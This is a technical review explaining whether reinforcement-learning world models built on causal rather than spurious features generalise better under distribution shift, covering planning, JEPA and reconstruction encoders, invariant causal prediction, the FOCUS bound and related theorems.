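# Do world models built on causal features generalise better under distribution shift in reinforcement learning?

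## The hypothesis and what its terms mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, often a camera image or a game screen, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent is trained to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Some agents learn a policy directly from experience. Others first learn a world model, which predicts how the environment changes in response to actions, and then use its predictions to plan or to train a policy on simulated experience.

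World models often fail when a scene looks different from the scenes in their training data, even if the task is the same. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) measured this on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. One model's success rate fell from 50.8% to 6% when the canvas behind the block changed colour. Such a difference between training and use is called distribution shift.

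One proposed explanation is causal. An image shows some things that determine what happens next, such as the position of a block, and others that only correlated with the outcome in the training data, such as the colour of the table. The hypothesis is that planning stays reliable under shift if the model's internal state holds the variables that cause outcomes, and fails more often if it holds features that only accompanied them. *Contrastive Unsupervised Learning of World Model with Invariant Causal Features* (Poudel, Pandya and Cipolla, 2022) states this as a rule that the model should extract an image's content (its causal variables) and leave out its style (its spurious variables).

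### How a world model makes a plan

A single image rarely shows everything that matters. For example, a photograph of a moving ball does not show its speed. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes the environment by a hidden state and three functions. The transition function gives the next hidden state from the current one and the action, the observation function gives the image the agent receives, and the reward function gives the reward. The agent has no access to these functions, so the paper's system, PlaNet, learns approximations of them from recorded episodes.

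Planning needs three learned parts. An encoder turns the current image, or the recent history of images and actions, into a latent state, which is a compact vector of numbers or a set of such vectors. A dynamics model, or predictor, takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. A reward model outputs the expected reward in a latent state. Repeatedly feeding the predictor its own output, with an action at each step, produces a rollout, which is a sequence of predicted latent states.

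PlaNet searches for a good plan with the cross-entropy method, which amounts to disciplined guessing:

1. Start from a normal distribution over action sequences of a fixed length, with mean zero and variance one for every action.
2. Draw many sequences from it, roll each one out from the current latent state, and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the sequences with the highest totals and refit the mean and variance to them.
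4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then take the first action of the final mean.

The agent executes that action, encodes the new observation and starts the search afresh.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) uses the same search without any reward. The encoder turns a user-supplied image of the goal into a latent state z_g, and the planner looks for the action sequence whose final predicted state ẑ_H minimises the squared distance ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖². On Push-T, the search draws 300 sequences per round, keeps 30 and runs for up to 30 rounds, so one plan can use 9,000 rollouts. Each rollout covers five predictions, or 25 simulator steps, and the agent executes the whole sequence before it plans again. The method does not guarantee the best plan, and prediction errors accumulate as the rollout gets longer.

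After the encoding step, the planner works only with latent states. A variable missing from the latent state cannot influence the plan, and an irrelevant variable in it can make the plan worse. Suppose the goal image was taken in dimmer light than the robot now works in. The distance to the goal then includes a lighting difference that no action can remove. If lighting has its own coordinates, it adds the same amount to every plan's distance, so the ranking of plans stays the same. If the coordinates mix lighting with position, the wrong plan can rank first.

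Some agents use the world model to look ahead only during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which trains a policy on the model's rollouts and then acts from that policy without further rollouts. The hypothesis still applies to such agents, because the policy takes the model's latent state as input.

### Why both main families can store background detail

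World models train their encoders in different ways, which affects what the latent state contains. Most experiments in this field use one of two families of world models.

Dreamer-style models reconstruct images. DreamerV3 does this with a decoder that rebuilds the input image from the latent state. Its training loss has three terms. The prediction loss penalises errors in the rebuilt image, the reward and the forecast of whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss trains the predictor to match the encoder's next latent state. The representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict. Hafner and colleagues tested which signal matters most by preventing either the image errors or the reward and value errors from shaping the latent state on 14 tasks. Performance depended mainly on image reconstruction.

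A decoder can reconstruct wallpaper only if the latent state describes the wallpaper. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a variant of Dreamer without reconstruction, notes that the pixel loss forces the hidden state to carry all information about the observation. The loss also weights pixels equally, regardless of importance, so a large patterned wall can contribute more to it than a small ball.

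A JEPA world model (the letters stand for joint-embedding predictive architecture) predicts the encoding of the next image instead of its pixels. In LeWorldModel the loss is

‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z),

where z_t is the encoding of the current image, a_t the action and Z a batch of encodings. The first term alone has a useless solution, because an encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes prediction trivial. Researchers call this collapse. SIGReg prevents it by pushing the encodings towards a bell-shaped distribution that spreads in every direction. Part of the appeal of JEPA is that detail nobody could predict, such as flicker, may drop out of the state. Another part is speed. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one JEPA model needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, against about four minutes for a planner that generates pixels.

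A static background is easy to predict, and *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) shows why this is a problem. Suppose the background is random noise that stays fixed within an episode but differs between episodes, and the encoder copies only this noise. Each encoding equals the next, so the prediction error is zero. The encodings vary between episodes, so the loss terms that penalise collapse are also zero. The loss is therefore as low as possible, even though the latent state contains nothing about the objects in the scene.

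Sobal and colleagues then trained models on a million short sequences of a moving dot and used a probe, a small model that reads a quantity off the latent state, to recover the dot's position. The probe could recover it from the JEPA models when the background noise changed at every frame, but not when the noise stayed fixed within each sequence. With reconstruction models, the probe worked in all these settings as long as the noise was at most one and a half times as bright as the dot. The researchers suspect that a JEPA model for driving might likewise encode clouds, which drift predictably, rather than traffic.

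*H-JEPA* (2026) objects that the zero-loss argument proves only that such an encoder is possible, not that training favours it. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) gives a reason why training would. It proves that, among all sets of features that fit into the latent state, an ideally trained JEPA encoder keeps the set whose current values carry the most information about its own next values. A fixed background determines its own future completely, so keeping it adds no prediction error, and it can displace a fast-moving object if the latent state has too little room for both. In simple scenes there may be room for everything. Maes and colleagues fitted a decoder to LeWorldModel's 192-number state that could redraw the whole scene, although the model was not trained to reconstruct images.

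Reconstruction models store the background because their loss includes every pixel, while JEPA models store it because static features are easy to predict. A model can also store a feature without relying on it. A latent state may hold the wall's colour as well as the block's position, and the colour does no harm until the predictor or the reward model starts to use it.

### Causes, interventions and spurious features

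The terms for this distinction come from structural causal models. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition, in which a model consists of a set of unobserved variables with a probability distribution, a set of observed variables, and a function for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and the unobserved variables that affect it.

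Take a robot that pushes a block across a table towards a goal region, a simplified version of an example in Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*. A laboratory recorded the training data in two sessions, with large blocks on a dark table in one and small blocks on a pale table in the other. A structural causal model of the recordings has four lines:

- block size ← f(session)
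- table colour ← g(session)
- next position ← position + k · push ÷ block size + noise
- reward ← 1 if the next position lies in the goal region, otherwise 0

An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other lines unchanged. Repainting the table replaces the line for colour with a constant, and the block slides as far as before. Swapping the block for a larger one shortens the slide. Block size is a causal variable because changing it, with the rest held fixed, changes the next state or the reward. Table colour is a spurious feature. It predicts the slide in the recordings only because the session influenced both colour and size. A common cause like this is called a confounder.

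A model can reach the same training loss on these recordings by using either size or colour. The two solutions give different predictions when the robot has to push a large block on a pale table. A model that relies on colour predicts a long slide, so the planner chooses a gentle push and the block stops short.

A world model predicts what follows an action. Kori and Russo give two conditions for reading that prediction as the effect of taking the action. The data must cover the relevant actions in the relevant states, and the actions must have been random or at least share no unrecorded cause with the outcome once the state is known. Otherwise the prediction is only a correlation. For example, suppose a human operator pushed blocks gently whenever the table felt slippery, and no camera recorded the slipperiness. The model will learn that gentle pushes send blocks a long way.

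Spurious links can also arise without careless experimental design. *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (2022) describes one in a learned model of a road junction. In dense traffic, a new car appeared at the edge of the modelled area three time steps after the lights turned green. The lights did not produce the car, which came from a queue already waiting there. A model could use this link to predict well early in training, when bad control of the lights kept the roads jammed. It could then lose accuracy as the agent improved and cleared the queues, because the agent's own progress would have shifted the distribution.

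### What papers mean by a "causal" state

Papers attach the word "causal" to several properties, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

Strictly, a state built on causal features holds the causes of the next state and the reward. This definition doesn't specify which parts of the next state matter for the task. Until someone decides that, clouds count as causal variables, because a cloud's present position is a cause of its next position.

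Other papers use the term to mean invariant features, whose relation to the outcome stays the same across the environments considered. Causes are linked to invariance because, given all the causes of an effect, the distribution of the effect does not change when other things in the system change. But an invariant feature need not be a cause. If every training room has one lamp directly overhead, a block's shadow predicts where the block will stop about as well as the block itself does. That relation holds across all the training rooms even though the shadow has no effect on the block, and it breaks in a room where light also comes through a window. Invariance is therefore better evidence of causation when the environments are more varied.

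Still others select the parts of the state that are controllable, meaning that the agent's actions can affect them, or reward-relevant, meaning that they affect present or future reward. These two criteria can differ. For example, a driver waiting to turn cannot control the oncoming cars, but the safety of the turn depends on them, so a filter for reward-relevance would keep the cars that a filter for controllability would discard.

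*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tests this case with small toy images. A patch in the corner of a 12-by-12 image showed one of two values, redrawn at random at every step. The agent could not influence the patch, but the patch determined which action earned the reward. After JEPA training without rewards, a probe recovered the value with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Adding the actions to the predictor's input, or training the model to infer the actions, did not help. Accuracy rose to 100% with reward prediction added, and also with reconstruction, though reconstruction kept the irrelevant patches too. Pendharkar designed the test to show that the failure exists, not to measure how common it is.

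JEPA training can still keep an unpredictable feature if it helps to predict other features. Levy and colleagues give the example of a traffic light whose next colour is impossible to predict, but whose current colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will set off. If the latent state also includes the cyclist, keeping the light helps prediction more than it hurts. In their experiments, an unpredictable feature became easier to recover from the latent state the more it helped to predict other features. Pendharkar's patch helped to predict only the reward, which was not part of the training loss.

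"Causal" also has an unrelated meaning in transformers, a type of neural network that many world models contain. A transformer relates the items of a sequence to each other through a mechanism called attention, and "causal attention" or "causal masking" means only that the network cannot look ahead in time. LeWorldModel's predictor has a causal mask, but this does not show whether its latent state represents causes.

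### Three tests that measure different things

Experiments on robustness to irrelevant features fall into three designs. A method can pass one and fail another.

In a test with matched distractors, the scene contains things that do not affect the task, and things of the same kind appear in training and in evaluation. *MotionJEPA* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of four control tasks with a wood texture and trained the models on the altered images. LeWorldModel's planning became substantially worse, above all on Push-T and on Reacher, a task with a two-joint arm. The test measures whether training still finds the important variables amid clutter. It involves little or no distribution shift, so success in it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. (Terminology varies here. *H-JEPA* uses "background" for what is constant within an episode and reserves "distractor" for things that move unpredictably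 and regardless of the agent's actions. The broader sense of "distractor" covers both.)

A test of unseen appearance uses colours, backgrounds or textures that were absent from the model's training, as when the Push-T canvas changed colour. The model may fail even if colour predicted nothing during training, because its encoder produces poor output for images unlike any it was trained on.

The experimental design closest to the hypothesis is the broken correlation, in which a feature that predicted the outcome in training no longer does, or predicts the opposite. Ding and colleagues trained a driving agent in a simulator where traffic was heavy by day and light by night, then evaluated it with that link broken. The reward of a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, fell from 1.00 to 0.56. In a task with a robot arm and a door, where the handle's position had been correlated with the door's,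 it fell from 1.00 to 0.08. These agents received short lists of state variables instead of images. Soft actor-critic also has no world model, so the results leave open how agents with world models would fare.

The two tasks also call for different remedies. In the first task, brightness is irrelevant to driving decisions, so an agent can safely ignore it. In the second, the handle and the door both matter, so the agent must keep both but drop the assumption that they move together. Ding and colleagues call the first case a distraction correlation and the second a composition correlation. A penalty that pushed the standard algorithm to use fewer inputs helped against distraction but not composition. A model must therefore learn the right relations between variables as well as choose the right variables.

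All three designs keep the task itself the same. Other shifts change the task, and the hypothesis then gives less reason to expect causal features to help. The test platform of Maes and colleagues separates visual changes from geometric and physical ones. If the table becomes slippery, the dynamics change, and the same push has a different effect. A model with the right variables will still predict wrongly unless they include friction and friction varied in training. A new layout, such as a wall in a new place, may leave every mechanism intact but lead the agent into situations that the data never covered. A new goal changes the reward. Keeping only the variables relevant to the old reward helps against clutter, but the state may then lack variables that the new reward depends on.

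### The hypothesis as a chain of claims

Stated exactly, the hypothesis joins three claims:

1. The latent state holds the causal variables, and the model's predictions depend on them and not on spurious features.
2. The encoder still reads those variables correctly in images that look new.
3. Given a correct latent state, the planner or policy acts well.

The first claim can hold without the second. An encoder trained only on dark blocks and pale tables may represent nothing but the block's position, and still get that position wrong when a pale block is on a dark table. The state then contains the causal variable with the wrong value, so choosing good variables does not by itself make the encoder accurate on unfamiliar images.

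The third claim can also fail on its own. In Two-Room, a simple navigation task, Maes and colleagues found that probes recovered the agent's position equally well from the latent states of LeWorldModel and PLDM, an earlier JEPA world model. For both models, a linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.996 with the true position. LeWorldModel still planned worse than PLDM, which they suggest may be due to the dynamics model or the planning procedure. A planner also looks for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, even if that prediction is wrong. When Maes and colleagues trained TD-MPC2, a world model without a decoder, on a fixed set of Push-T recordings, it succeeded in 12% of trials. They conjecture that it chose actions unlike those in the recordings, for which its predictor was unreliable.

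An agent's final success rate is not enough to identify which component failed or which one a new method improved. Training on recoloured images may help the encoder represent new scenes more accurately without changing the choice of variables. Using a vision network pretrained on millions of photographs may have the same effect. To attribute a gain to causal structure, an experiment needs a matched control, which is a model with the same data, training and planner that lacks only the causal component.

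## When theory guarantees that a causal state transfers

The mathematical case for causal features starts with measured variables, such as the size of a block in centimetres. Under stated conditions, a predictor that uses the causal variables provably stays correct when the environment changes. Extending that result to images, long plans and learned encoders requires further assumptions, some of which are hard to meet.

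### Why causes keep their predictive value

For the robot that pushes blocks across a table, the argument has four steps:

1. The rule that produces a block's next position is a mechanism, and its only inputs are the direct causes (current position, push and block size) and random noise.
2. A change elsewhere, such as a repainted table or a new mix of block sizes, leaves this mechanism alone.
3. For any given position, push and size, the next position therefore has the same distribution as before.
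4. A predictor that has learned this distribution is still correct after the change.

The predictor needs all the direct causes. If it omits size, it learns the average slide of the blocks in the training data, and it predicts wrongly for a delivery of larger blocks even though the mechanism is the same. The training environments together must also cover every value that the causal factors can take, a condition that Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) call causal support in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*. A model trained only on small blocks has to extrapolate to large ones.

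Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, run the argument backwards to find causes. If the causes predict equally well everywhere, then a set of inputs whose relation to the outcome varies between environments cannot be the full set of causes. (An environment here is a batch of data gathered under one set of conditions.) Their method, invariant causal prediction, works as follows:

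1. List every possible set of input variables.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome has the same distribution given those inputs in every environment.
3. Discard the sets that fail.
4. Return only the variables that all the remaining sets share.

The true set of causes should pass the test, so any variable that appears in every passing set must be a cause. At a 5% significance level, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning even one variable that is not a cause.

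The robot's two recording sessions, one with large blocks on a dark table and one with small blocks on a pale table, are an example. If every candidate set includes position and push, only size and colour are in question. Both pass the test. Colour passes because no colour appears in both sessions, so nothing in the data contradicts it. Neither variable is in every passing set, so the method returns neither. If we add a session with large blocks on a pale table, colour on its own fails, because blocks on a pale table slide far in one session and only a short way in another. Every set that still passes contains size, so the method returns size.

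The method is conservative. In 100 simulated scenarios, Peters and colleagues found that it kept false selections within the 5% limit, while every competing method had an error rate of 40% or more in some scenarios. It was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for the competing method LiNGAM.

How many causes the method can find depends on the environments, and with only one environment it finds none. For linear models with normally distributed noise and no hidden variables, the paper proves that the method finds all the causes if, for every variable except the outcome, some environment sets that variable alone to a value other than its usual average. This condition is not always necessary, since one well-placed intervention is enough for some causal structures. Changing a variable unrelated to all the others does not help the method find any causes.

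### Block MDPs: many images, one hidden state

A world model has to predict several steps ahead, and it usually receives images instead of a list of variables. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to this case. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal description of a reinforcement learning task, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a block MDP, the agent sees observations instead of the state itself. One state can produce many different observations, but each observation belongs to only one state. For example, new wallpaper in a kitchen changes the image but not the task of washing the dishes.

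The environments in this theory share their hidden states, dynamics and rewards, and differ only in the observations those states produce. The representation should treat two observations as equal if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next situations with the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping all the direct and indirect causes of the reward gives such a representation. For example, the direct causes alone are not enough in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but predicting future rewards also requires their velocities.

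Besides the block structure, the proof needs two assumptions:

- Given the current observation, the next values of its variables are independent of each other.
- Each environment comes from an intervention on a single observed variable, and that variable is not among the direct or indirect causes of the reward.

To find the right variables, the method applies invariant causal prediction to the reward, then to each variable found, until no new ones appear. Like invariant causal prediction itself, this requires varied training environments. If the lighting never varied in training, for example, a representation that includes lighting would pass every test. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the method is guaranteed to find all the right ones only when the relationships are linear.

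The theorem assumes that the observation is a list of variables, some of which make up the hidden state. Pixels do not fit this assumption, so for images the researchers instead train a neural network, with no theorem to guarantee that it finds the causes. The network has one latent state shared by all environments and another specific to each, and training penalises it when the environment an image came from can be identified from the shared state.

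One test of the model used Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, with two background colours in training and two others in evaluation. The model's prediction error on the new backgrounds was lower than that of a model trained on pooled data from the same two environments. This comparison controls for the variety of the data but not for the extra network parts, and it measures prediction rather than planning. In another test, a network learned to imitate an expert's actions and was evaluated on a new camera angle. Its error on the new angle still rose during training, but more slowly than the errors of the comparison models.

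Two environments are few if the features themselves have to be learned. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a popular method that looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. They prove that, even with unlimited data and a linear link between features and observations, the method finds the right classifier only if there are more environments than dimensions of spurious variation, so ten such dimensions require at least eleven environments. With fewer environments, the solution relies on spurious features, and a classifier that uses only those features can reach a lower training error than the best invariant one. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show that the version used in practice can also miss the invariant features in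 very simple problems, and then generalise worse than ordinary training.

### The FOCUS bound on a policy's value

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much keeping the wrong variables harms a world model. Its method, FOCUS, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself.

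The analysis starts with one cause c, one spurious variable s and an outcome y = b·c + noise. In the training data s closely follows the cause, so that s ≈ g·c. A linear model can then move some weight λ onto the spurious variable and predict

ŷ = (b − λg)·c + λ·s.

In training, the two terms with λ nearly cancel, so this model fits the data almost as well as the correct one. Once the link between s and c breaks, the prediction is off by λ(s − g·c), which can reach λ(1 + |g|) times the largest value the variables take. Under a standard penalty on large weights, λ grows as the training correlation gets tighter. If b and g are both 1, the paper's formula gives a λ of one fifth when s has as much independent variation as c, and λ approaches one third when the correlation is nearly perfect.

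The main theorem carries this error over to a policy's value V, the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The gap between the value in the learned model and the value in reality is at most

(2√2 · R_max / (1−γ)²) · √ε_π + (γ · R_max · S_max / (2(1−γ)²)) · [n_s·ε_c + (1 + g_max) · λ_max · n_s(n_s + n_a) · R_spu].

The symbols have these meanings:

- R_max and S_max are the largest reward and the largest value of a state variable.
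- ε_π limits how far the policy may differ from the one that collected the data.
- n_s and n_a are the numbers of state variables and action variables.
- ε_c is the error that remains when a model uses only the true causes.
- g_max and λ_max are the largest values of |g| and λ for any spurious variable.
- R_spu is the share of the model's possible input links that are spurious.

The model predicts each of the n_s state variables from n_s + n_a inputs, which makes n_s(n_s + n_a) possible links. A toy car with six state variables and one action has 42. If each of the six predictions uses one spurious input, R_spu is 6/42, or one seventh. The last term is proportional to R_spu, so it is zero when there are no spurious links. The other two terms remain, because a purely causal model still has ordinary prediction error and still does worse if the new policy behaves very differently from the recorded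 one.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, and a smaller bound does not prove a smaller error. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, S_max = 1, g_max = 1 and λ_max = 1/3, a single spurious link adds 3,300 to the bound, although no policy's value can exceed 100. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting the size of the error. The theorem also assumes linear relationships and a known causal graph. Zhu and colleagues name the second assumption as a limitation, since in practice the graph has to be learned from data.

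FOCUS estimates the graph by running statistical tests of whether each current variable is still related to each next-step variable when the other current variables are held fixed. It then masks the predictor inputs that appear irrelevant and trains a policy with an existing algorithm, MOPO. Plain MOPO uses all the inputs, so it is a closely matched control. A third method, LNCM, estimates the graph differently.

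The experiments used the toy car and Inverted Pendulum, a balancing task. The recordings came from random actions, a single half-trained policy ("medium"), or that policy's whole training history ("replay"). The table shows the average returns.

| Task and data | FOCUS | MOPO | LNCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, random | 68.1 ± 20.9 | −30.3 ± 49.9 | 9.9 ± 42.5 |
| Car, medium | −58.9 ± 41.3 | −50.1 ± 34.2 | −5.4 ± 32.5 |
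| Car, replay | 86.2 ± 18.2 | 46.2 ± 28.1 | 11.4 ± 24.0 |
| Pendulum, random | 23.5 ± 17.9 | 8.5 ± 6.2 | 13.3 ± 0.9 |
| Pendulum, medium | 24.9 ± 14.1 | 2.5 ± 0.08 | 3.1 ± 0.7 |
| Pendulum, replay | 49.2 ± 19.0 | 43.4 ± 7.7 | 16.3 ± 6.4 |

FOCUS beat MOPO in five of the six cases. FOCUS classified 99.3% of the links correctly, against 52% for LNCM, so LNCM serves as a rough check on whether hiding inputs helps even when the graph is wrong, and hiding them mostly did not help much. FOCUS's advantage over MOPO was smaller on the varied replay data than on the random data, as the theory suggests, because varied data weaken spurious correlations.

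The medium car data do not fit this pattern, because all three methods failed on them. These data are the least varied, so the spurious links should do the most harm there and FOCUS should gain the most. Zhu and colleagues conclude that even a causal model can fail when the data are extremely biased.

The FOCUS experiments leave out most tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that provides the pendulum, because nearly every variable in those tasks influences nearly every other. The simulator runs many small physics steps between two recorded states, and in that time an effect spreads through the robot's joints. FOCUS then has no spurious links to remove and turns into plain MOPO. The gain from a sparse causal graph can therefore depend on the time between recorded states.

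### When a spurious feature predicts better

A correct causal predictor can be less accurate than a spurious one. Suppose a model uses a noisy sensor reading of a block's weight to predict, with 80% accuracy, whether a push will move the block. In training, colour agrees with the outcome 90% of the time because most of the heavy blocks happen to be red. After training, colour agrees with the outcome with probability p, so a colour model's accuracy is p, while the weight model's stays at 80%.

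The colour model is therefore better whenever p is above 0.8. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.85, the colour model's accuracy drops by five percentage points but is still five points higher than the other model's. At p = 0.5 colour is useless, and at p = 0.1 the colour model is wrong nine times out of ten.

Giving a model both inputs does not solve the problem. Suppose half of the training pushes move the block, and the two inputs err independently. Colour is right and the weight reading wrong in 18% of training pushes (0.9 × 0.2), while the reverse is true in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). The most accurate rule on the training data therefore always follows colour, so its accuracy after the shift is again p.

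Which model to prefer depends on the shifts one expects and on how bad the worst case would be. If p stays at 0.9 at nine sites out of ten and reverses to 0.1 at the tenth, the colour model averages 82% and beats the weight model, yet it scores only 10% at the tenth site.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) give the general result for linear models in *Anchor regression*. The causal coefficients minimise the worst-case error over interventions of any strength on the inputs. On data like the training data, ordinary regression does at least as well and often better. Real shifts are seldom arbitrarily strong, so the paper proposes a compromise with an adjustable penalty. At the lowest relevant penalty, the method is ordinary regression, and higher penalties protect against larger shifts. Under some further assumptions, the solution approaches the causal one as the penalty grows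 without bound. Whether real shifts are large enough to favour causal predictors is an empirical question.

### How errors grow over a plan

The weight-and-colour example involves one prediction, whereas a planner feeds each prediction into the next. Let ε be the largest error the predictor adds in one step, and let L be its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it magnifies a difference between two input states. If the starting state is off by e₀, the error after n steps is at most

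Lⁿ · e₀ + ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a bound of this kind, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the dynamics shrink differences. With ε = 0.01 and no initial error, the bound for L = 0.8 is 0.03 after five steps and 0.05 after 25. For L = 1.2, it grows from 0.07 to 4.7 over the same steps.

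State errors accumulate along the plan, and so do the reward errors they cause. Bounds on a policy's value therefore often grow with the square of the planning horizon, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as a major issue for learned models. In the FOCUS bound, this growth appears as the factor 1/(1−γ)². The survey proposes constraining L, a remedy unrelated to causal structure.

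Causal inputs can help by keeping ε small after a shift. Spurious inputs are especially harmful in a long plan because their errors tend to point the same way and add up, whereas random errors would partly cancel. For example, a pale table stays the same colour throughout the plan, so if that colour makes the model overestimate each slide by 2 cm, the block will be 10 cm short of where the plan expects it after five pushes.

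A small prediction error on recorded data also does not guarantee a good plan. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sunrise from a rooster's crowing. The model may make no mistakes on the recorded data, but a planner using it to produce sunshine would force the rooster to crow.

### Where the premises fail

**Unobserved causes.** Suppose some blocks are hollow and others solid, but they look identical. The average distance that blocks of a given size slide then depends on the mix of hollow and solid blocks, which may change with a new supplier. Size still affects how far a block slides, but the relation between them is no longer invariant. Invariant causal prediction offers some protection against this. Peters and colleagues show that when its assumptions fail, it often returns no causes, and that under some conditions its only mistakes are naming indirect causes as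 direct ones. An empty result is reasonable in scientific work, but it doesn't help a robot that has to choose an action.

Block MDPs avoid this ambiguity by assuming that each image can come from only one state. Vuong and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption for classification. Different causes can produce the same image, but only if they imply the same label probabilities. They also prove that a classifier can be optimal in every environment only if its encoder keeps all the information about the invariant features. Training that removes spurious detail must therefore preserve the information about causes.

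Invariant causal prediction allows interventions on any variable except the outcome. This is often a mild restriction when there is only one outcome. But a world model predicts every variable in its state, so each one is an outcome, and a change in how any of them evolves, such as when a table becomes slippery, breaks the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues therefore permit changes only in variables that never influence the reward, directly or indirectly, so their theorem covers new wallpaper but not a heavier arm or a worn motor.

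All these guarantees assume that the variables' values are known, so they don't cover the second claim of the hypothesis, that the encoder still infers those variables correctly from images that look new. The 80% in the weight example also assumes that the sensor works as well as before. If the new conditions make its readings less reliable and the weight model's accuracy drops to 60%, colour becomes the better predictor for any p above 0.6.

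The gap is visible in another of Zhang and colleagues' theorems, which limits the prediction error in a new environment to

δ + 2L·W.

Here δ is the model's error in the training environment, and L again limits how much the dynamics magnify differences. W measures how far the latent states in the new environment lie from those in training. If new wallpaper makes the encoder produce latent states far from those in training, W is large and the guarantee is weak. A small W doesn't prove that the encoder reads the images correctly. An encoder that swapped left and right whenever the table was pale could produce the same overall spread of latent states, and every plan would go the wrong way. The theorem excludes such an encoder by assuming that the mapping from images to states is valid. The researchers acknowledge that the problem can become arbitrarily hard when environments share no observations,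 and they concentrate on cases where the observations overlap in a structured way.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that training for invariance does not close the gap when images depend non-linearly on the underlying features. They construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the ideal invariant one near the training data, but like an ordinary predictor that uses spurious features almost everywhere else. Its training score is nearly optimal, even with the penalty for non-invariance included. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it relies on spurious features for nearly every input. If the spurious correlation is reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero.

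The theory therefore applies more directly to broken correlations than to unseen appearances. *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar divide in classification, between correlation shift and diversity shift. When a model trained on photographs of horses is given a sketch of one, the same features still matter, but the network may no longer be able to detect them. *RePo*, which presents a world model trained to discard unpredictable detail, notes in practice that the latent dynamics can still apply in a new scene while the encoder fails on its images.

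## Whether robust agents must learn causal models, and whether images reveal them

The theorems so far show that a model of the causes yields good predictions under shift. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a converse, that an agent must have learned the causes if it copes with a broad enough set of shifts. A fortunate choice of architecture, for example, could not make it that reliable without such learning. Kori and Russo cite the result as a direct motivation for causal world models. However, the original proof does not cover tasks in which actions change the environment, which make up most of reinforcement learning.

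### The theorem and its assumptions

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent may observe some of the variables. It makes one decision and receives a utility (a numerical payoff) that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy. For example, if a winning bet earns one point and a losing bet earns nothing, an agent that wins 75% of its bets when the best policy would win 80% has a regret of 0.05.

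The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as fixing a block's size at "small" or moving an object ten centimetres to the left. Random mixtures of these changes also count. The agent learns which shift has occurred and must then choose well without further training.

If the agent's regret is at most δ after every such shift, its choices determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility, including the arrows and the probabilities. With zero regret, the model is exact. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy after any of these shifts.

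The proof needs several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility. Classifying a photograph meets this condition, but pushing a block does not.
- The best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. Otherwise one fixed policy would be best everywhere, and the agent would have nothing to learn.
- The network includes every common cause of its variables, each variable has finitely many values, and whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function.
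- The environment is not finely tuned. For example, a variable might change only how widely another one varies and never its average, so that no decision depends on it. Such coincidences have probability zero if the environment's parameters come from a smooth distribution.

### Reading causes off an agent's bets

Richens and Everitt illustrate the proof with two binary variables. In a version with blocks, a spectator bets on whether a block will slide far or stop short, and wins one point for a correct bet. The bet does not move the block, so the task meets the first assumption. The spectator sees nothing beforehand but hears which intervention will take place. Small blocks slide far with probability 0.8 and large ones with probability 0.4. An experimenter who does not know these numbers can recover them as follows:

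1. Announce that the block will be small. The spectator bets on "far".
2. Announce instead that someone will stop the block early. The spectator bets on "short".
3. Announce a mixture, with probability q of a small block and otherwise an early stop. If p is the unknown probability that a small block slides far, "far" wins with probability pq and "short" with probability 1 − pq. The best bet therefore changes at q = 1/(2p).
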